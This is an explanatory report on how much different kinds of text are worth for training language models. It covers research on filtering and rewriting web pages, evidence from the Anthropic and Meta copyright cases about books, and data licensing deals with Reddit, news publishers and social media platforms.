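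Better filters could also put off the shortage. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) describes a method that sorts web pages more finely and selects from the quality tiers just below the top one. Models trained on the selected pages had 11% lower loss on a set of mathematics problems and 14% lower loss on a set of programming tasks than models trained on the whole top tier. Models trained on pages selected from even lower tiers also beat the top-tier models on programming. Some of the benefit of unfiltered text may therefore come from good pages that a single quality score wrongly rejects.

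### Rewriting poor pages

A developer can have a language model rewrite a poor page instead of discarding it or training on it as it is. The plumber's unpunctuated reply about a dripping tap could become a short, clear guide that passes a quality filter. *Recycling the Web* (2025) introduces a way to do this for pages that pass basic rules but fail the quality filter. A model identifies the page's purpose and writes an improved version, which goes back into the training set. Adding these versions improved results across several methods of selecting the good original pages.

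*RePro* (2025) describes a model trained to rewrite web pages faithfully. Of the rewritten pages that a classifier rated as high quality, 31% to 43% came from low-quality originals with three earlier methods, and the share was considerably higher with the new method. But a higher rating is weak evidence that a page has become more useful, because a rewrite can raise a page's score without adding information, as the chocolate and rose tea review showed.

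Training results are a better test, but they conflict. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) reports on continual pretraining in Portuguese, evaluated on 44 tasks. In models with 7 billion parameters, rewriting good text raised the score by 3.4 points, and rewriting poor text by only 0.5. In models with 1.1 billion parameters, the pattern was weaker and less consistent. By contrast, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that the quality of the original pages hardly mattered if the developer mixed the rewritten text with good ordinary text. The instructions given to the rewriting model mattered most, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters were often good enough to do the rewriting.

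The difference may come from the rest of the training mixture. Good ordinary text can supply the facts that rewritten poor pages lack, so the rewritten pages only need to add variety. A cautious developer could rewrite only the pages that narrowly fail the filter, as *From Data to Device* (2026) describes for a German model with 2.7 billion parameters.

Rewriting can also extend the supply of good text, since a reworded page may be more useful for training than an exact repeat. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes experiments in which a model rewrites each web page many times as a Wikipedia article. The rewritten versions averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals, so they probably omit some details. Ardalani and colleagues found that a mixture of synthetic and natural text consistently beat either alone, and that the best proportions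 changed with model size and compute.

Mohri and colleagues left synthetic text out of their experiments but consider how it might change the results. If poor pages contain useful information, adding synthetic rewrites of good pages would only delay the point at which unfiltered text overtakes filtered text. But if poor pages mainly keep a model from memorizing the good ones, synthetic text might do that better, and that point might never come.

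## What companies pay for and what court filings disclose

Companies that build commercial models can test training text on a scale that few academic teams can afford, but they rarely publish the results. Their spending gives some idea of which text they value. Lawsuits by authors have also made public internal messages, test results and plans from Anthropic and Meta. This evidence shows what developers believe about a source, but they can be wrong, and they can buy text for reasons that have little to do with training.

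### Anthropic's printed books

Anthropic bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, to turn into digital text. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away, according to Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors. Anthropic had earlier downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, but became less willing to train on those for legal reasons.

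An Anthropic co-founder thought books could teach a model "how to write well" instead of "low quality internet speak", though this was an expectation about style rather than a test result. The Norwegian experiment with newspapers and nonfiction is consistent with it, since most of the improvement there was on tests of correct language.

Books also supply a lot of text. At the average length of the Project Gutenberg books in Dolma, a million books would contain about 107 billion tokens, or 25 times as many as Dolma's Wikipedia and Wikibooks text. Anthropic's purchase could therefore reflect the value of either quality or volume. A developer who had already used most of the good web pages might buy millions of books mainly to get a large amount of new text that needs little filtering.

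### Meta's tests with pirated books

Much more is public about Meta, because three authors sued it in July 2023 for training its Llama models on their books. *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) lists the sources of the training text for Llama 1 and 2. About two-thirds of the text came from Common Crawl, and the rest came from Wikipedia, GitHub, research papers, Stack Exchange and two collections of books.

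Although books were a small part of this mixture, Meta's staff especially wanted more of them. One employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books", and another that it was "really important for us to get books data ASAP". One reason was that a book keeps the same style and a coherent structure over hundreds of pages, which helps a model learn to work with long inputs. The average web page in Dolma has only 660 tokens, so even a very large crawl gives a model little practice at this. Books are also generally better written than web pages.

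In October 2022, Meta downloaded Library Genesis (LibGen), a large collection of pirated books and articles, to test whether such text would improve Llama. If it did, the company planned to license the same works or similar ones. In Meta's first experiment with books, adding science, technology and fiction titles raised Llama's performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 4.5%, while adding only fiction raised it by 6%. On SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, the gains reached 5.5%.

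The difference between 4.5% and 6% is small enough to be chance, so these results don't show that fiction works better than a mixture of books. The gains are more convincing because they agree with other evidence. Removing books from the Pile hurt common-sense scores, and adding fiction in the Norwegian study improved common-sense reasoning, which is close to what SIQA measures. Novels describe in great detail how people react to each other, so a benefit on social questions is plausible. But a company choosing text for a coding assistant would learn very little from either benchmark.

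Meta's later decisions show that it took the results seriously. In spring 2023, after licensing talks failed and the question went up to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to train on LibGen. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, which combines several pirate libraries. Meta evidently expected the books to be worth the legal risk, but it paid nothing for them, so their dollar value can't be inferred from the decision.

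Meta's engineers also tested whether giving Llama 3 the sources of its training text would improve the output. The published experiments with web addresses suggest that it might. The engineers were uncertain after their own tests, according to Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025).

### One book and a whole library

In court, Meta argued that individual books by the authors suing it had almost no value as training data. One of its expert witnesses said that a single book changed Llama's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, which was no different from noise.

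The figure is believable. A book of 107,000 tokens is about one part in 140 million of a 15-trillion-token training run, and no practical experiment could measure its effect. If scores from repeat runs have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and the book adds 0.06 points, researchers would need about 2,200 runs with the book and another 2,200 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors.

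But the 0.06% figure is better understood as an upper limit, below which an effect can't be distinguished from noise. Multiplying it by the number of books gives absurd results, since a hundred books would account for the whole 6% gain from fiction and a million would improve the model by 60,000%.

Overlap also makes a single book look almost worthless, as it does a single newspaper. Suppose that novels teach a model to follow a long story, and that *n* novels raise its score by

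10 × (1 − e^(−n/1,000)) points.

With 10,000 novels, the gain is almost exactly 10 points. Removing any one of them lowers the score by about 0.0000005 points, because the other 9,999 provide nearly the same gain. The 10,000 individual losses add up to only 0.005 points, but removing all the novels at once would lower the score by the full 10.

Meta's expert could therefore be right about individual books and its engineers right about books as a whole. Which measure matters for payment depends on who is selling. A developer can easily do without any one novelist, so a novelist negotiating alone has little bargaining power. If all publishers negotiated together, the developer would risk losing nearly all recent books. *Plaintiffs’ Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) argued that publishers could get their authors' consent and sell collective licences. Meta replied that books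 are only a small part of what it needs, and that nobody could negotiate this way for the millions of other works in a web crawl.

Both sides had legal reasons to describe the value of books as they did. Meta needed to argue that individual books had no market value, but it also had to justify copying them whole. The authors' lawyers stressed the high demand for books, yet they also argued that Meta didn't need the pirated ones. The lawyers pointed out that Meta had built versions of Llama without LibGen, and claimed that piracy made its models only "marginally better relative to some of its competitors". Messages that Meta's staff wrote before the lawsuit are better evidence than either side's arguments, because the staff were trying to improve a model when they wrote them.

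The District Court noted that both sides agreed that models work better with more high-quality text, and it concluded that a whole book does more to train a model than half of it. The court did not have to decide how much more.

### Meta's plans to license text

Meta tried to license books before it turned to piracy, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. According to the District Court, Meta had difficulty negotiating because individual authors, not publishers, usually hold the right to license a book for AI training, and no organization sells those rights collectively. Some publishers did not reply, and only one proposed a price.

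The authors' lawyers gave a less innocent explanation, quoting a Meta employee who warned that if the company licensed a single book, "we won't be able to lean into the fair use strategy". Fair use is the American rule that allows some copying without permission, and the employee evidently feared that paying for one book would weaken Meta's claim that it could use the others for free. If so, Meta had a reason not to license even a cheap and useful book.

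Meta later returned to licensing. *Plaintiffs’ Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* quotes a June 2024 strategy document in which Meta set a goal of getting about 10% to 20% of Llama 4's text from licences. Staff had studied rival developers' deals with News Corp, the *Financial Times* and *The Atlantic*. In another document, Meta estimated that OpenAI was spending well over $230 million a year on licensed data. This is a guess about a competitor, but it suggests that Meta thought its rivals considered such text worth large sums.

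Meta described the same documents very differently. Its lawyers said the company saw licences as a "surgical lever" for obtaining small amounts of necessary text that it couldn't get in other ways. They also quoted staff as writing that no reasonable budget could buy the "tens of trillions of high quality tokens" needed for an advanced model.

For a training set of 20 trillion tokens, the goal of 10% to 20% would mean 2 to 4 trillion licensed tokens, or the equivalent of 19 to 37 million books. Meta could hardly have reached that with recent commercial books alone, so the plan probably depended on other kinds of text as well. The goal shows that Meta expected to need a lot of text from outside the open web, but not that Meta obtained it or that the text improved Llama 4.

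### Reddit's contracts with Google and OpenAI

Reddit is the clearest case of a company selling forum posts for AI. As it prepared to go public in early 2024, it disclosed data licensing contracts worth a total of $203 million, with terms of two to three years. Press reports put its agreement with Google at about $60 million a year. OpenAI signed a separate agreement in May 2024. Both companies get new posts through Reddit's data interface and can use them in their products as well as in training.

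According to Reddit's filings, licensing brought in about $43 million in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly 5% of the company's $805 million in revenue. A year earlier, it brought in $35 million, or 7% of $500 million. Licensing has grown, but much more slowly than advertising. The filings combine licensing with smaller items such as paid memberships, so the income from data alone is probably a little lower.

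These sums show that large developers want Reddit's posts enough to pay for a source that many earlier models used for free. Meta gave two practical reasons for such deals. A platform like Reddit can supply a large volume of varied conversation, and a buyer needs only one contract to get it. An equal amount of text from commercial books might require thousands of negotiations. The convenience of a single contract has nothing to do with how much a model learns from each token.

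Press reports have raised doubts about whether the buyers will renew their contracts. A developer that already has the archive of forum posts can keep training new models on it where the contract and the law allow, and only needs to keep paying for posts written since. A refusal to renew would therefore be stronger evidence about the value of new posts than about the value of old ones.

Reddit has also moved to show posts only to logged-in users. This would make it harder for crawlers to collect for free what Google and OpenAI pay for, which would strengthen Reddit's position in negotiations. It could also remove Reddit threads from Common Crawl, and open training sets could lose many of the informal explanations they now contain. The licence price would then rise even if the posts were no more useful for training.

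### News publishers

In recent news licences, AI companies often pay to use articles in up-to-date answers, and sometimes also to train models. In April 2025, the *Washington Post* agreed to let OpenAI show summaries, quotations and links to its articles in ChatGPT. In May 2025, the *New York Times* licensed its articles to Amazon, which may display excerpts in products such as Alexa and also train its models on the text. Press reports put the price at $20 million to $25 million a year. In December 2025, Meta announced agreements with CNN, Fox News, *USA Today*, *Le Monde* and others to give its assistant current news. In February 2026, Microsoft opened a marketplace in which publishers earn money according to how much AI products use their articles.

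An AI assistant can look up an article and use it in an answer without having trained on it, so a payment for that use isn't evidence that the article is good training text. When one contract covers both training and answers, as Amazon's does with the *New York Times*, the price doesn't show how much the buyer would have paid for training alone.

Meta similarly argued in court that nobody had established whether the competitors' deals its staff had studied were copyright licences, payments for access to data, or payments for real-time information. Meta had an interest in saying so, because it wanted to show that no market for training licences existed. But the uncertainty is real, since companies publish few of their contracts.

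News archives have qualities that a developer might want for training. Meta described large news publications as a source of timely information and "factually rich text dating back decades". Publishers usually own their articles, so one agreement can cover a very large amount of text, as with Reddit. The contracts show that several large companies consider news worth paying for, but otherwise they add little to the Norwegian evidence on newspapers.

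### Posts on X, Facebook and Instagram

The largest social media companies mostly use their users' posts themselves instead of selling them. Since November 2024, X's terms have allowed it to train AI models on users' posts. In June 2025, X changed its developer rules to forbid outside developers from training large models on those posts. Grok, which belongs to the same corporate group, can still use them. The posts therefore have no market price, although X clearly thinks they are worth keeping from competitors.

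Meta says it trains on public posts and comments by adults on Facebook and Instagram, but not on private messages between friends and family. It began using public content from the European Union in May 2025, after giving users there a way to object.

Meta did not always train on data from its own products. It stated in its 2023 paper on Llama 2 that the training text included none. The company left out an enormous supply of social media posts that it already held, while its staff were urgently looking for books. Meta may have valued books much more highly, but it may also have left out the posts because using them raised privacy problems that books did not. The staff also wanted a range of sources. One Meta witness told the court that a model trained only on social media posts would not be good at writing computer code.

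### Why price is a poor measure of training value

The same book can have very different prices. A pirated copy costs nothing, and a second-hand one may cost a few dollars. In November 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its nonfiction authors a three-year AI licence at $5,000 per title, split equally between author and publisher. A model would learn the same from all three copies, so something other than the text's training value must explain the difference in price.

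*Fair Use and AI Training* (Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues, 2025) compares the rulings on Anthropic and Meta, which two judges in the same district issued two days apart. Both judges found that training a model on the books in these cases was highly transformative, meaning that it served a very different purpose from the originals. This counts in favor of fair use.

The judges disagreed about how to treat the copies. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025), Judge Alsup considered three uses separately. He allowed training and turning printed books into digital copies, but not building a library from pirated copies. In the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria made a single assessment because Meta had downloaded all the books to train its models. Under Judge Alsup's approach, a developer has a good reason to pay for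 a paper copy even if it already has the identical text from a pirate site, so part of what Anthropic spent on books went toward legal safety.

Judge Chhabria's ruling also shows how a court can change the price of text without changing how useful it is for training. He held that authors could not count lost training licences as harm, because the copier would then lose every fair use case. That weakens authors' position in negotiations. But he also wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases, because models can flood the market with competing books. Meta won because these thirteen authors had presented almost no evidence of such harm. If later plaintiffs succeed, developers will have to pay far more for the same books.

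Companies may also pay for convenience or to keep up with rivals. Meta cited an agreement in which the buyer paid for access to a collection of legal opinions, although they were already in the public domain and needed no copyright licence. In Meta's 2024 strategy, staff noted that competitors were "securing large partnerships" for training data. A company in that position may sign a deal partly to avoid falling behind, or pay extra for exclusive rights to put its rivals at a disadvantage, without knowing how much the text will improve its model.

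Some of the most useful training text is free. Anyone can download Wikipedia and Common Crawl, the main source for Llama 1 and 2, at no charge. The price of a text therefore doesn't measure its value for training.

The price of text depends on what the buyer still lacks. According to *Plaintiffs’ Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, Meta planned in 2024 to compare publishers' catalogs with Anna's Archive, a pirate library, and approach only the publishers with the most books missing from it. A publisher whose whole catalog was already there would have received no offer, however useful its books had been for training Llama.
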